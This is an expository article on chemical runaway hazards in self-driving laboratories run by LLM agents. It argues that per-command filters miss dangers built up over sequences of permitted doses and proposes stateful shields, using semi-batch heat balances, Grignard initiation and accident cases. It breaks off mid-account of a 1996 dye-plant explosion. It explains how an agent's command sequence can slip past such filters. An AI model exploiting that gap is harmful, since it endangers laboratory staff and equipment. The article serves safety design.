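# Chemical hazards that arise from sequences of individually permitted laboratory commands

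## Command filters and the hidden state of a reaction

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and operates the instruments. In recent versions, this software is an agent, a program that uses a large language model to propose an experiment, send commands to pumps, heaters and stirrers, read the results and propose the next experiment. Because the agent can make mistakes, engineers put checks between it and the equipment. A simple check, called a per-command filter, compares each command with fixed limits on volume, flow rate or temperature, and with a list of chemicals that must not be mixed. It passes or blocks each command without regard to what came before.

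Every filter of this kind misses some chemical hazards because no single command contains them. For example, a pump may add permitted portions of reagent to a mixture that has not started to react, so the reagent accumulates. Or a reaction may release heat slightly faster than the cooling water removes it, and continue for an hour. Either can lead to thermal runaway, self-accelerating heating that occurs when a reaction releases heat faster than the equipment removes it. A 2016 issue of the European Commission's *MAHBulletin*, written for plant operators and regulators, lists 29 examples of events that can start a runaway reaction. They include high temperature and high reactant concentration, which a filter designer would expect, but also a low operating temperature, a reactant that pools in the equipment during start-up, and procedure steps out of order.

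### From a plan to a pump stroke

An agent's plan reaches the equipment in stages. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain, applied to a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. The agent or a human scientist writes a configuration that states what should happen, for instance that pump 2 should dispense a volume of 0.7 at a flow rate of 4. A compiler checks the configuration and turns it into a graph of steps and their dependencies. A scheduler assigns the steps to instruments, an execution engine sends them out, and a device interface translates each step into the bytes its instrument accepts. The pump receives a short string of numbers that contains no information about the vessel at the other end of the tube.

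Checks can run at any of these stages. In the Michigan design, the compiler checks parameter ranges and the order of dependencies before anything runs, and the execution engine checks conditions that exist only at the moment of execution. For example, it allows a request to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is free and 80 °C is within both its safe operating range and its calibrated range. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a longer series of checks. The software compares the agent's request with the approved limits of the experimental campaign, confirms that the sample exists, and then checks the request against a list of approved methods, the queue's capacity and the instrument's state.

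The limits that command filters enforce are mostly familiar. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists container capacities, clearances for moving parts, maximum agitation speeds and chemical compatibility matrices, which are tables of reagents that must not be combined. *APEXA* (2026) describes five tests that run before each motor movement at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source: the limit switch, the permitted range of positions, a guard against moves of more than half the range, the velocity and the duration. The tests run in the server's code, so the language model cannot skip them.

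*A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* warns that optimisation algorithms may suggest experiments at unsafe temperatures or concentrations, and a range check stops many of those. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter for a trapped-ion laboratory (a physics laboratory that holds charged atoms in electric fields). The filter is guaranteed to protect the hardware, for example by capping radio-frequency power, but the paper explicitly excludes whether an experimental sequence is sensible from its scope. That limit may be acceptable in a physics laboratory, but in chemistry the danger often comes from the sequence.

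### The same command after two histories

Suppose a vessel holds one reactant and an agent has added twenty 5 mL portions of another. Each portion is under the volume limit, the pump runs at a permitted rate, and the compatibility table allows the pair because they are meant to react. In one case, the working vessel, each portion reacted soon after it was added and the cooling jacket removed the heat. In the other, the dormant vessel, the reaction never started, perhaps because the mixture was too cold or an impurity inhibited it, and all twenty portions remain unreacted.

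The agent now asks for portion twenty-one. In the working vessel this is harmless. In the dormant vessel the portion adds to a store of reagent that may react all at once, and we can suppose the store is now just large enough to boil the solvent if it does. The command is the same in both cases, so a filter whose only input is the command must return the same result. It will either allow a dangerous addition to the dormant vessel or block a safe one to the working vessel. Better limits do not help, because any set of limits still gives a single result for this command.

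Tighter limits on each command would not remove the hazard. With portions of 1 mL, the same amount of unreacted reagent would build up after a hundred commands instead of twenty. A slower pump would only delay the buildup, since a reaction that has not begun consumes nothing at any rate of addition. A per-command filter is enough for thermal safety if the supply bottle holds so little reagent that all of it could react at once without reaching a dangerous temperature, because every sequence of commands is then thermally safe. Some small-scale chemistry probably meets this condition. Where the bottle holds more, somebody has to limit the total added, and software can do so only by keeping a running sum, which is a form of memory.

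A temperature reading may not let the filter distinguish the two vessels, because both can be at exactly the same temperature. The unreacted reagent in the dormant vessel has released no heat, so the thermometer shows what it would show if the reagent were inert. In the working vessel, the reaction released heat, but the jacket removed it.

Measuring heat flow, which takes a more sophisticated sensor, does not distinguish the two vessels either. *Kinetic Model from Qr Measurement*, a presentation by the chemicals company Johnson Matthey, gives the heat flow through a reactor wall as the heat-transfer coefficient times the wetted area times the difference between reactor and jacket temperature. Heat flow is a good live measure of how fast a reaction is running, but between portions it is close to zero in both vessels, because the reaction has finished in one and has not begun in the other.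 The liquid level is also the same in both, and even a perfect log of additions would show twenty portions in each.

The two vessels differ in how much of the reagent has reacted, and the evidence for this is in their history. After each portion, the jacket of the working vessel had to absorb a pulse of heat, while the jacket of the dormant vessel did not. Any check, however many inputs it has, must give the same result for two histories that produce the same inputs. A sound check therefore needs inputs that differ wherever the safe answer differs. For a reaction that gives off heat, those inputs must include some estimate of the process state, meaning the quantities that determine what the mixture can do next: its contents, the unreacted amounts, the temperature, the mixing and the available cooling.

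### The heat balance of a semi-batch reactor

The example describes semi-batch operation, in which one reactant is in the vessel from the start and a pump adds the other gradually, so that the addition rate can limit the heat release. According to Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues in *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints*, controlling the feed helps the equipment both remove the heat of normal operation and withstand a cooling failure. But the addition rate controls the heat release only while the reaction consumes the added reactant as fast as the pump supplies it.

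Steensma and Westerterp (1988), in *Thermally Safe Operation of a Cooled Semi-Batch Reactor*, state the heat balance of such a vessel in words: absorption equals production minus cooling plus input. In symbols, for a well-stirred mixture,

m·cp·(dT/dt) = r·V·(−ΔH) − U·A·(T − Tc) + F·cp·(Tin − T)

The left side is the heat that stays in the mixture each second, which equals its mass m times its heat capacity per kilogram cp times the rate at which its temperature T rises. The production term on the right is the reaction rate per unit volume r times the volume V times −ΔH, the heat released per mole of reaction. The cooling term contains the heat-transfer coefficient U, the wall area A and the coolant temperature Tc. The last term is the effect of the feed, which enters at mass flow F and temperature Tin and usually cools the mixture a little.

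Everything awkward is in r. For the reaction of one molecule of A with one of B, Ubrich and colleagues use

r = k0·exp(−Ea/RT)·NA·NB/V²

where k0 and the activation energy Ea are constants of the reaction, R is the gas constant, and NA and NB are the moles of A and B that have not yet reacted. The heat release therefore depends on how much of each reactant is left and, exponentially, on the temperature. A dosing command states neither. Recent models keep the same structure: *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) takes as its state the inventory of every species plus the temperature.

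Cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across the wall. Salim and Sharratt (2019), in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, plot heat production against temperature as a curve and heat removal as a straight line, which cross at two points. At the lower crossing, a small rise in temperature increases cooling more than heat production, so the mixture returns to its earlier temperature. At the upper crossing, the same rise increases production more than cooling, so the temperature keeps rising. If the coolant warms or deposits foul the wall, the two crossings move toward each other and eventually vanish, leaving no steady temperature.

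Lowering the coolant temperature can make a reaction more dangerous. Steensma and Westerterp calculated what happens when only the coolant temperature changes. With coolant above about 41 °C, the reaction kept up with the feed and the temperature stayed near its intended course. At about 27 °C, the reactants accumulated, then ignited and heated the mixture by nearly the full 122 °C that the reaction could supply. At 22 °C and below, the reaction did not ignite. Ran, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Criteria for Solid−Liquid Heterogeneous Systems in Semibatch Reactors*, simulated a solid fed into a liquid and found an even narrower margin between no ignition, with coolant at 11 °C, and runaway, at 12 °C. At 37 °C the reaction was smooth. These are model results for particular sets of constants, so the temperatures do not carry over to other reactions. In each series, though, an upper limit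 on the setpoint would have allowed the worst case.

### Accumulation and the cooling-failure temperature

Two quantities describe the store of unreacted material. Accumulation, X, is the share of the total reactive charge that the pump has added but has not yet reacted. It lies between 0 and 1, and Steensma and Westerterp point out that only an infinitely fast reaction would keep it at 0. The adiabatic temperature rise, ΔTad, is how much the temperature would rise if all the reaction heat stayed in the mixture. For a whole batch in which N moles react, it is N·(−ΔH) divided by the product of the final mass and the specific heat capacity.

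Imagine now that the cooling fails. The best response, according to Ubrich and colleagues, is to stop the feed at once, and yet the reaction continues on whatever is already in the vessel. A large reactor has little wall for its volume, so that, as the trade magazine Industria Química puts it, it behaves like a perfectly insulated flask. The heat has nowhere to go, and the mixture approaches the cooling-failure temperature:

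Tcf = T + X × ΔTad × (final mass / present mass)

T is the temperature at the moment of failure. X × ΔTad is the part of the total temperature rise that the accumulated reagent can still cause. The mass ratio is needed because ΔTad refers to the full vessel at the end of dosing. Earlier in the batch there is less liquid, so the same heat warms it more. The ratio therefore starts above 1 and falls to 1 when dosing ends.

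Ubrich and colleagues write the same quantity in moles, as T + min(NA, NB)·(−ΔH)/(ρ·cp·V), where ρ is density. The two forms agree if the heat capacity is constant, because ρ·V is the present mass and X is min(NA, NB) divided by N. The formula uses the minimum because the reaction ends when the scarcer reactant runs out. Once the dosed reactant exceeds what remains of the other, more dosing therefore doesn't increase the heat that the reaction can still release.

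Salim and Sharratt teach a shorter version, T + X × ΔTad, which omits the mass ratio. If ΔTad is based on the final mass, this version is exact at the end of dosing but too low before then. The underestimate can matter because accumulation may well peak in the middle of the feed.

Safety engineers compare the highest value of Tcf over the batch with two limits. The first is the highest temperature the equipment can stand, often the boiling point of the mixture in an open vessel. The second is the temperature at which the mixture begins to decompose, because decomposition can release a second, larger amount of heat. In the earlier example, the thermometers in both vessels show the same temperature, but Tcf can differ greatly. In the working vessel X is close to 0 and Tcf is about equal to T, while in the dormant vessel X is large and Tcf may be far above the boiling point.

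The formula assumes that the mixture is uniform, which is false if the stirrer has stopped, and it includes only the intended reaction. It tends to overstate the peak temperature in a small flask, which loses much more heat through its walls than a production reactor does. This overestimate makes a filter err on the side of safety, but it also causes some unnecessary blocks.

### Within every limit and past recovery

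A state is recoverable if some available sequence of actions keeps the process within its limits. A state within the limits can still be unrecoverable, because a reaction can produce heat faster than the vessel can remove it. Suppose a mixture is at 60 °C in a vessel with a limit of 100 °C, with the pump off, the volume normal and the cooling valve fully open. If the accumulated reagent already releases more heat than the jacket can remove, the temperature rises, and heat production then grows faster than heat removal. The mixture will pass 100 °C whatever the agent orders next, unless the reagent runs out first. At 60 °C nothing has violated a limit, and neither did the earlier dose that determined the outcome.

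Salim and Sharratt describe the same boundary in terms of time. Their "time of no return" is how long an uncooled mixture takes to reach its critical temperature. Cooling restored after that point cannot bring the temperature down. An alarm set at 100 °C would sound too late for cooling to help.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the equipment as well as the mixture. A plant reactor with an emergency supply of cold solvent can recover from states that a robot with a syringe pump and a hotplate cannot, because the robot can do little except stop pumping and heating. For the same chemistry, a shield for the robot would have to block commands sooner.

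The cooling-failure temperature, Tcf, gives a convenient but strict test. If Tcf is below both ceilings, stopping the feed is enough even without cooling. If Tcf is above a ceiling, the process may still be recoverable, but only while the cooling works and removes heat faster than the reaction produces it. Ubrich and colleagues therefore impose two constraints: the heat from reaction and feed must not exceed the maximum that the jacket can remove, and Tcf must not exceed a set maximum. Neither constraint implies the other. In their constant-temperature example, the heat-removal constraint limited the feed early in the batch and the Tcf constraint limited it later. Control engineers have a more general tool for keeping a process within such a region, called a control barrier function. This is a function of the process state that is positive where the process is safe, and the controller must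 limit how fast it decreases.

### Four designs for the check

Designers can give a check more or less to work with. The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

| Design | What the check receives | A rule it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | The proposed command | No dose above 5 mL |
| Command plus live readings | The command and present sensor values | No dosing above 40 °C |
| Command plus tracked process state | The command and a running estimate of contents and unreacted amounts | No dosing while accumulation exceeds 20% |
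| Tracked state plus lookahead | The same estimate and a model of what the command leads to | No dose after which a cooling failure would boil the mixture |

Live readings are useful because they show when a mixture is already overheating, a lid is open or a heater is in use. They do not record earlier steps, so they miss the hazard in the dormant vessel. Designs that track process state are called stateful shields. They pass or block a command using a maintained record or estimate of what is in the equipment and what has been done to it.

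Software engineers and chemists use the word "state" for different things. The example laboratory state that Yang and colleagues print records the status and settings of pumps, relays, a balance and a measuring instrument. It prevents conflicts between devices and may be enough for measuring ionic conductivity, but it has no entry for unreacted reagent. *LabEvolver* (2026), a design for wet-laboratory agents, makes its safety gate an explicit function of the current state and the proposed action, and updates the state from feedback after every step. Its example is a mechanical conflict, in which the gate blocks the robot from picking up a pH meter while its arm still holds a test tube. Such a gate could also stop portion twenty-one if someone added the unreacted amount to the state and supplied a way to estimate it.

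*The Use of On-line Calorimetry in the Optimisation of Isothermal Semi-Batch Reactors* describes a fairly old way to do so. Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues fed 2-butanol into propionic anhydride at 70 °C in a laboratory calorimeter. Every eight seconds, a computer calculated the heat released by the reaction from the temperature difference between reactor and jacket, corrected for the feed, mixing and heat losses, and added it to a running total. Dividing that total by the heat of complete reaction gave the conversion. The computer then calculated Tcf from the conversion and the amount fed, and stopped the pump whenever Tcf came within a chosen margin of its maximum. The method needed no model of the reaction's speed.

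The estimated conversion stayed within about 5% of two other determinations, although Ubrich and colleagues expect errors of about 10% on industrial processes. The method depends on an accurate heat of reaction. Their first measurement gave 52.5 kJ per mole, and corrections for incomplete conversion and the cooling effect of mixing raised it to 62.5. With the lower figure, the computer would have overestimated conversion and underestimated Tcf, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

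They also compared this scheme with the fastest constant feed that respects the same ceiling, and the tracked version gave about 20% more conversion. A constant feed has to be slow enough for the worst moment of the batch, so it is slower than necessary the rest of the time. The comparison comes from one reaction at small scale, but it gives a rough estimate of how much conversion is lost when a fixed limit is strict enough to be safe. Even then, the limit is safe only if the reaction starts on time.

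The calorimeter's computer could rely on the current value of Tcf because it controlled the pump stroke by stroke, and the margin covered a single stroke. An agent's command may be much larger, such as 50 mL over ten minutes, so Tcf can be acceptable when the command arrives and unacceptable halfway through the dose. The check therefore needs lookahead. Before the pump runs, it uses a model to predict what the command would lead to, including under a fault. The crudest prediction treats the entire dose as unreacted and adds it to X. This requires no knowledge of reaction rates and is safe with respect to the thermal store, but it blocks many doses that would have reacted as they were added.

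Using a model of the reaction rate allows larger doses but introduces its own errors. A model that assumes the reaction is running will predict that most of the 50 mL is consumed during the ten minutes. If the reaction has not started, the whole dose is still in the vessel, unreacted.

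## A reaction that starts late: dosing a Grignard preparation

The dormant vessel has a well-known counterpart in organic chemistry, the preparation of a Grignard reagent. Chemists make the reagent by reacting an organic halide (a carbon compound that contains chlorine, bromine or iodine) with pieces of magnesium in an ether solvent. Manufacturers of drugs and fine chemicals use it widely because it is good at forming new carbon–carbon bonds. The magnesium is usually in the vessel from the start and a pump adds the halide gradually, which makes this a semi-batch operation. The reaction gives off a great deal of heat, and it often does not start when the first halide goes in.

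### Why the start is late

The halide reacts at the surface of the metal, but magnesium that has stood in air carries a thin layer of oxide, and very little happens until the halide reaches bare metal. Chemists call this delay the induction period. Traces of water prolong it by destroying the first Grignard reagent that forms. The induction period ends with initiation, when the reaction begins to consume halide at a useful rate. Many procedures include a small amount of an initiator, which activates the metal.

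The length of the induction period is hard to predict. Alfred Schnyder, a Swiss consultant in chemical safety, attributes this to properties of the magnesium surface that chemists cannot measure. The University of Kentucky's guidance for its own laboratories (2026) also lists low-quality magnesium and halides whose bulky groups hinder the reaction. Water affects the delay, and *Safety aspects of the process control of Grignard reactions*, by Kryk, Hessel and colleagues, reports that water impurities also considerably change how the mixture heats up. Newer equipment has not removed the difficulty. In *Continuous-Flow Synthesis of Primary Vinylarenes via Inline Grignard Reagent Formation* (2025), chemists pumped the halide through a column of magnesium turnings, and their first obstacle was activating the metal repeatably.

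The factor k0 in the earlier rate equation is constant, but in a Grignard preparation the corresponding factor depends on how much active metal the halide can reach. It can rise from almost nothing to a large value within minutes, while the temperature and the amounts of reactants barely change. A rate model fitted to batches that were already reacting is therefore unreliable during the induction period.

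Once the reaction starts, it accelerates because its heat raises the rate, as in any exothermic reaction, and because the attack on the magnesium exposes more of the metal. The severity depends almost entirely on how much unreacted halide is already in the vessel. *Preparation of Grignard Reagents* (am Ende, Clifford and colleagues, 1999) lists overpressure, discharge of the vessel's contents and explosion among the possible results at larger scale.

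Continued dosing during the induction period adds to the unreacted halide in the vessel. Trying to start the reaction again with another portion of halide has the same effect. Heating the mixture or adding more initiator may start the reaction, but it then begins with everything that earlier attempts left in the vessel. According to the University of Kentucky's guidance, a failed or interrupted start is likely to lead to premature addition, and possibly then to a runaway.

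An automated system can easily make this mistake, because retrying is the normal response to a step that had no visible effect. Retrying is harmless when repeating the command changes nothing further, as with setting a heater to 35 °C. But repeating a 10 mL addition leaves 20 mL added to the vessel, even if the first addition appeared to have failed.

### Five hundred litres without a reaction

ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, describes a plant that did this with a 4,000-litre reactor. A technician finishing his shift had to load 21 kg of an 18% initiator solution, but he confused it with the pure grade and loaded 3.8 kg. That would have been the right mass of pure initiator (18% of 21 kg), but he apparently took it from the solution. If so, the reactor received about 0.7 kg of active initiator, less than a fifth of what it needed.

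The technician at the next station did not know this. He added the first 36 litres of a brominated halide, saw no reaction, and added another 36 litres. The process sheet required a supervisor's approval to add more without a reaction, but the supervisors were off that Saturday and he did not ask. He then noticed slight bubbling, which encouraged him to continue in 10-litre portions. After each one he waited for the temperature to rise, but it did not. By the time he called the on-call manager, he had added 500 litres, including more than forty of the 10-litre portions.

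The manager stopped the feed and had the mixture cooled to 0 °C with slow stirring so that the plant could reprocess it later. Nothing happened for 72 hours, and then the temperature rose abruptly. Ten minutes later the staff began to flood the reactor with water, which reacts violently with Grignard reagents. The mixture boiled, and the pressure broke the rupture disc, a plate designed to burst at 0.4 bar before the vessel fails. ARIA reports no further consequences.

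Every small portion was less than a third of the volume that the procedure prescribed for the first addition. A per-command filter with a limit of 36 litres would have passed all of them. A filter that pauses dosing when the mixture warms would also have passed them, because the mixture did not warm. The technician's practice was better than either filter because he looked for evidence of a start after each portion. But he checked forty times without finding any, and nothing in the plant made the next addition depend on the result. Control engineers call such a connection a permissive, meaning a condition on the process state that must hold before the control system allows a step.

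ARIA does not explain the bubbling. Magnesium gives off hydrogen when it meets traces of water or acid, so gas can form without any Grignard reaction. A weak Grignard reaction on a few patches of metal is also possible. Neither would have consumed much of the halide. The amount of halide remaining was what mattered for the next portion, and bubbles are very poor evidence of that amount.

The lack of heat from the vessel over the 72-hour weekend was also easy to misread. It meant only that the halide had not reacted, because cooling had delayed the start of the reaction and left all the halide in place. A stateful shield would have had to keep treating the vessel as loaded until it had evidence that the halide had reacted or been removed, even though dosing had stopped and the thermometer showed 0 °C.

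A record of the vessel's contents could have caught the error earlier, when the initiator was added, if it held both mass and concentration, because 0.7 kg of active substance is far less than 3.8 kg. However, the technician who mistook one grade for the other might well have entered the wrong grade too, and the record would then have shown a correct charge. Evidence of initiation does not depend on what the technician entered, which is a good reason for a shield to require it even when the record shows no error.

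Afterwards the company clarified the amounts in the process sheet and added hold points to the start of the reaction, where the operator must stop until a condition is met. It also banned weekend starts and required operators to start the reaction at the beginning of a shift, so that they could see the synthesis through. The hold points address the forty additions, while the shift rule addresses the handover, when the knowledge that something was unusual was lost. A laboratory agent that begins a new session halfway through a synthesis is in the same position as the second technician, unless the shield keeps its record outside the agent.

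### Confirming the start before dosing continues

Mettler Toledo, which sells infrared instruments, describes the standard precaution in *Grignard Reaction Progression*, its summary of the am Ende study. The chemist adds less than 10% of the halide, heats the mixture to reflux, waits for a rise in temperature, and then feeds the rest. At reflux, the solvent boils and its vapour condenses and runs back into the vessel. This makes the start of the reaction hard to see, because a boiling liquid stays near its boiling point and extra heat produces more vapour but hardly any rise in temperature.

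am Ende and colleagues replaced the thermometer with an infrared probe inside the vessel. The halide absorbs infrared light at characteristic wavelengths, so the strength of the absorption shows how much of it the liquid contains. In their procedure, the operator adds about 5% of the halide. The absorption rises with the addition, stays up for as long as the reaction is dormant, and falls when the reaction starts to consume the halide. According to Mettler Toledo, the researchers took a reading every minute for half an hour and saw the halide accumulate before initiation. Only when the first portion has reacted does the operator feed the remaining 95%. The probe stays in use, so that the operator can halt the feed if the reaction stalls. It can also measure the water in the solvent beforehand and so detect one cause of a late start before any halide goes in.

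Such a probe can distinguish the working vessel from the dormant one even between portions, because the halide concentration is near zero in the working vessel and high in the dormant one. With this live reading, a shield no longer has to reconstruct that part of the process state from a correct log of every earlier addition. It still needs the volume of the mixture and the heat of reaction to convert the reading into a temperature.

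am Ende and colleagues say that their method can identify initiation definitively. That may be too strong for every plant. Wong, Singh and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Magnesium to Grignard Reaction Kinetic through on-Line Monitoring*, describe trials of infrared, near-infrared and Raman probes at the drug company Eli Lilly, and all three techniques ran into difficulties during scale-up. A Grignard mixture contains metal chips and often solid salts. If solids coat an infrared probe and keep the liquid away from it, the halide signal falls, just as it would if the halide had reacted. This error would release the rest of the feed into a dormant vessel. A sensible guard is to require the signal of the Grignard product to rise while that of the halide falls, which the infrared method permits because the probe can follow both.

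Kryk, Hessel and Schmitt (2007), in *Improvement of process safety and efficiency of Grignard reactions by real-time monitoring*, describe a different system. It calculates a running heat and mass balance, which it uses to detect the start of the reaction and estimate how much halide has accumulated. It then calculates the temperature rise and pressure that this halide could still cause. They tested the system in a miniplant, a small-scale version of a production plant, and regard it as a basis for fully automated control. In *Safety-oriented on-line monitoring of Grignard reactions*, they explain that they prefer ordinary process signals because on-line analysers are expensive and fragile. However, a heat balance can detect the start only through heat, so it has to distinguish a small early reaction from everything else that warms or cools the vessel.

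An automated laboratory has already used this kind of confirmation. In *Standardization and Control of Grignard Reactions in a Universal Chemical Synthesis Machine*, Bornemann‐Pfeiffer, Wolf and colleagues (2021) connected a benchtop nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument to the Chemputer, a robot that runs syntheses written as computer programs. NMR identifies compounds by how their atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. The researchers chose it partly because solid particles often interfere with optical probes. The software compared the concentrations, and the rates at which they changed, with set thresholds. It waited for initiation, let the first heat subside, and then added more halide in small amounts until the Grignard reagent was no longer forming fast enough.

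For comparison, the researchers ran the same syntheses with a fixed wait of 15 minutes. In the eight runs with feedback, initiation took between about 3 and 26 minutes, and in six of them it took well under 15. Two feedback runs of the same synthesis, with nominally the same procedure, took 7 and 26 minutes. In the slower run, a program with the fixed wait would have moved on 11 minutes before the reaction started. The batches were small, with 6 to 19 g of product, and the study was mainly about yield and wasted reagent, so it does not show how the robot would have handled a dangerous buildup of halide. But the spread in initiation times means that a fixed wait long enough for most runs can still end before the reaction starts.

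### Twelve permitted doses

An invented example shows how a shield could use this information. The jacket holds a mixture at 35 °C in a solvent that boils at 66 °C, and the reaction has not started. The adiabatic temperature rise of the whole batch is 120 K, based on the final mass. The plan is to add the halide in twelve equal doses, over which the mass in the vessel grows from 70% to 100% of its final value. With the formula given earlier, the cooling-failure temperature Tcf changes as follows.

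| Doses added | Accumulation | Mass, share of final | Tcf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 72.5% | 49 °C |
| 2 | 16.7% | 75% | 62 °C |
| 3 | 25% | 77.5% | 74 °C |
| 6 | 50% | 85% | 106 °C |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 155 °C |

The doses are identical, so a per-command filter that allows the first allows all twelve. A shield that requires Tcf to stay below the boiling point allows two and blocks the third. If each dose reacts before the next arrives, at most one dose is unreacted at any time, Tcf stays between 45 and 49 °C for the whole batch, and the shield never intervenes. The shield also allows every dose in a slower reaction where half of the unreacted halide is consumed between doses, because Tcf peaks just under 59 °C.

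The third dose would not by itself wreck the equipment. In an open vessel, once the mixture reaches its boiling point, further heat evaporates solvent instead of raising the temperature. With round values for an organic solvent (a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram and kelvin, and 400 kJ to evaporate a kilogram), a reaction that started after three doses would boil off about 4% of the mixture, which a condenser can probably handle, while one that started after twelve would boil off nearly half. The boiling point is therefore a cautious ceiling, since below it safety does not depend on the condenser. This ceiling cannot be used for the many Grignard preparations that are deliberately run at reflux, because the mixture is already at its boiling point and any unreacted halide puts Tcf above it. For these, the designer has to limit the amount and rate of vapour instead, to what the condenser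 and vent can take.

Whether the shield allows the third dose depends on small details in the calculation. The short version of the formula, which omits the mass ratio, gives 65 °C after three doses, one degree below boiling, so a shield using it would allow the third dose. The heat of reaction matters as much. If the true adiabatic rise were above about 140 K instead of 120 K, even the second dose would cross the ceiling.

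The wording of the rule can also let accumulation exceed the limit. Suppose the shield uses the rule from the earlier table, which forbids dosing while accumulation exceeds 20%. After two doses accumulation is 16.7%, so the rule permits a third dose, which raises accumulation to 25%. The shield therefore has to evaluate the state that the dose would produce. When the reaction may be dormant, the shield should count the whole new dose as unreacted.

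Heating needs the same check. Two unreacted doses of halide can raise the temperature by 27 K, so the mixture must stay below about 39 °C to avoid boiling when the reaction starts. An agent that sees no reaction may reasonably decide to warm the mixture to 45 °C. This command is usually harmless and adds no reagent, but here it raises Tcf from 62 to 72 °C. A shield that supervises only the pump would not check this command. After one dose, the mixture could be warmed to 52 °C before reaching the same limit. It is therefore safer to try to start the reaction early, while the vessel holds little halide, which is the reasoning behind the 5% portion of am Ende and colleagues. In this example, 5% of the halide would bring Tcf to only 43 °C.

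A still smaller trial portion would be safer, but its reaction would be harder to detect. If 5% of the halide reacts, it can warm the mixture by about 8 K. With 1%, the mixture warms by less than 2 K, which heat losses or an unsteady jacket temperature could hide. An infrared probe has a similar problem at low concentrations. The trial portion has to be small enough to be harmless and large enough to give a clear signal. If a thermometer is the only instrument, the range of suitable sizes may be narrow in a small flask that loses heat quickly.

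### A cap, a deadline and false signs

Two rules follow from the cases so far. A cap on unreacted reagent blocks any command that would take Tcf above the ceiling. An initiation deadline stops the preparation if evidence of a start has not appeared within a set time after the first dose. Both rules need a definition of evidence that the reaction has started. The obvious one, a rise in temperature, is easily met without initiation, because mixing two liquids can release heat, and a warm feed, a warmer jacket or a side reaction with water can also heat the vessel.

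Suppose that in the invented example each dose warms the mixture by 2 K through mixing alone, before the jacket brings it back to 35 °C. If the software takes any rise of 1 K as proof that the reaction has started and sets accumulation to zero, it will do so after every dose. The cap then never applies, all twelve doses go in, and Tcf reaches 155 °C despite the rule meant to prevent this.

The cap is much more reliable if the software credits each temperature rise in proportion to its size. The complete reaction of the first dose would warm the mixture by about 14 K, so a rise of 2 K is evidence that at most a seventh of the dose has reacted. The software counts the other six sevenths as unreacted. When the agent requests the third dose, the calculated Tcf is 70 °C, which is below the true 74 °C but still above the ceiling, so the shield blocks the dose. The shield would allow the third dose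 only if mixing alone warmed the mixture by at least about 4 K per dose, and it would then block the fourth. Engineers can reduce the error further by measuring the heat of mixing in advance and subtracting it, as Ubrich and colleagues did in their calorimeter.

The next table compares this version of the cap with a simple deadline. The doses come every ten minutes, and the deadline is 25 minutes after the first. Dosing continues until then, and any rise of 1 K permanently satisfies the deadline. The temperatures are the highest true values of Tcf that each rule permits.

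| In the vessel | Cap with proportional credit | Simple deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Each dose reacts promptly | All twelve doses pass; 49 °C | All twelve doses pass; 49 °C |
| No reaction, no false sign | Third dose blocked; 62 °C | Fourth dose blocked; 74 °C |
| No reaction, mixing adds 2 K per dose | Third dose blocked; 62 °C | All twelve doses pass; 155 °C |
| Reaction stalls after the fifth dose | Eighth dose blocked; 58 °C | All twelve doses pass; 105 °C |

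The comparison makes the deadline look slightly worse than it is, because the deadline's worst result comes from the poor definition of evidence. With a proportional test, it would stop the third case after three doses. The stall is a separate problem. Software often records a start as a flag that stays set, but a Grignard reaction can start, stop and start again, which is why am Ende and colleagues keep the probe running through the whole feed. Evidence of initiation therefore has to expire, and the shield should require new evidence after each dose, or continuously if the feed is continuous.

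Errors in proportional credit can accumulate over a long batch. If the software overestimates the heat of each dose by 20%, then after five doses it has credited six as reacted. If the reaction then stalled, this surplus would hide the first unreacted dose. The software can prevent this by never recording more reagent as reacted than has been added.

The cap blocks a third dose, but the vessel can then stand loaded with the first two for an hour or a weekend. The calculation that a late start would heat the mixture to a tolerable 62 °C assumes that the stirrer is running, the solvent has not evaporated and nobody has raised the jacket temperature. These assumptions become less certain with every hour, and in the French case the reaction started on the third day. The deadline limits the wait by setting a time when a chemist must decide what to do.

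With the cap in place, the deadline can be long, because no halide goes in beyond the cap and an hour's wait doesn't increase the amount of unreacted halide. One of Bornemann‐Pfeiffer and colleagues' runs started after 26 minutes and gave a good yield. Under a 15-minute deadline, it would have been abandoned for no benefit. Without a cap, the designer has to choose between a long deadline, which leaves time for many doses, and a short one, which means abandoning healthy batches.

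The fixed wait in the Chemputer comparison and an initiation deadline can both be 15-minute timers, but the program must respond differently when they expire. After the fixed wait, it continues with the synthesis. When an initiation deadline expires, it must stop adding halide and initiator, stop heating, keep the stirrer and cooling available, and call someone who knows the chemistry. It should not automatically add water. It also should not cool the mixture and report the vessel as safe, because the halide is still in it.

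## A batch that was cooled too far

In a Grignard preparation, halide builds up because the reaction has not started. Reagent can also build up in a reaction that starts reliably, if the mixture gets too cold during the feed. *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a safety bulletin for plant workers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), illustrates this with a 1996 explosion at a British dye factory. In the original investigation, *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate* (2001), Partington and Waldram found the same buildup but concluded that it could not have caused the explosion alone. Partington worked for the factory's owner and Waldram for the laboratory that ran the tests.

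### Batch 123

The factory belonged to Holliday Dyes and Chemicals in Huddersfield. The company had run the process more than 100 times a year for several years without incident. Operators dissolved an aromatic amine in sulphuric acid in a 2,270-litre reactor, then added nitrosyl sulphuric acid (NSA) over about five hours. NSA turns the amine into a diazonium salt, which is unstable and gives off gas when it decomposes. The process instructions required a temperature between 30 and 40 °C while the NSA was being added.

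Each batch used four drums of NSA. Operators emptied one drum at a time into a head tank that held little more than a drum, and the NSA then ran into the reactor through an orifice plate, which restricted the flow. The factory's hardware therefore limited both the portion size and the rate of addition, which are the kinds of limits a per-command filter enforces.

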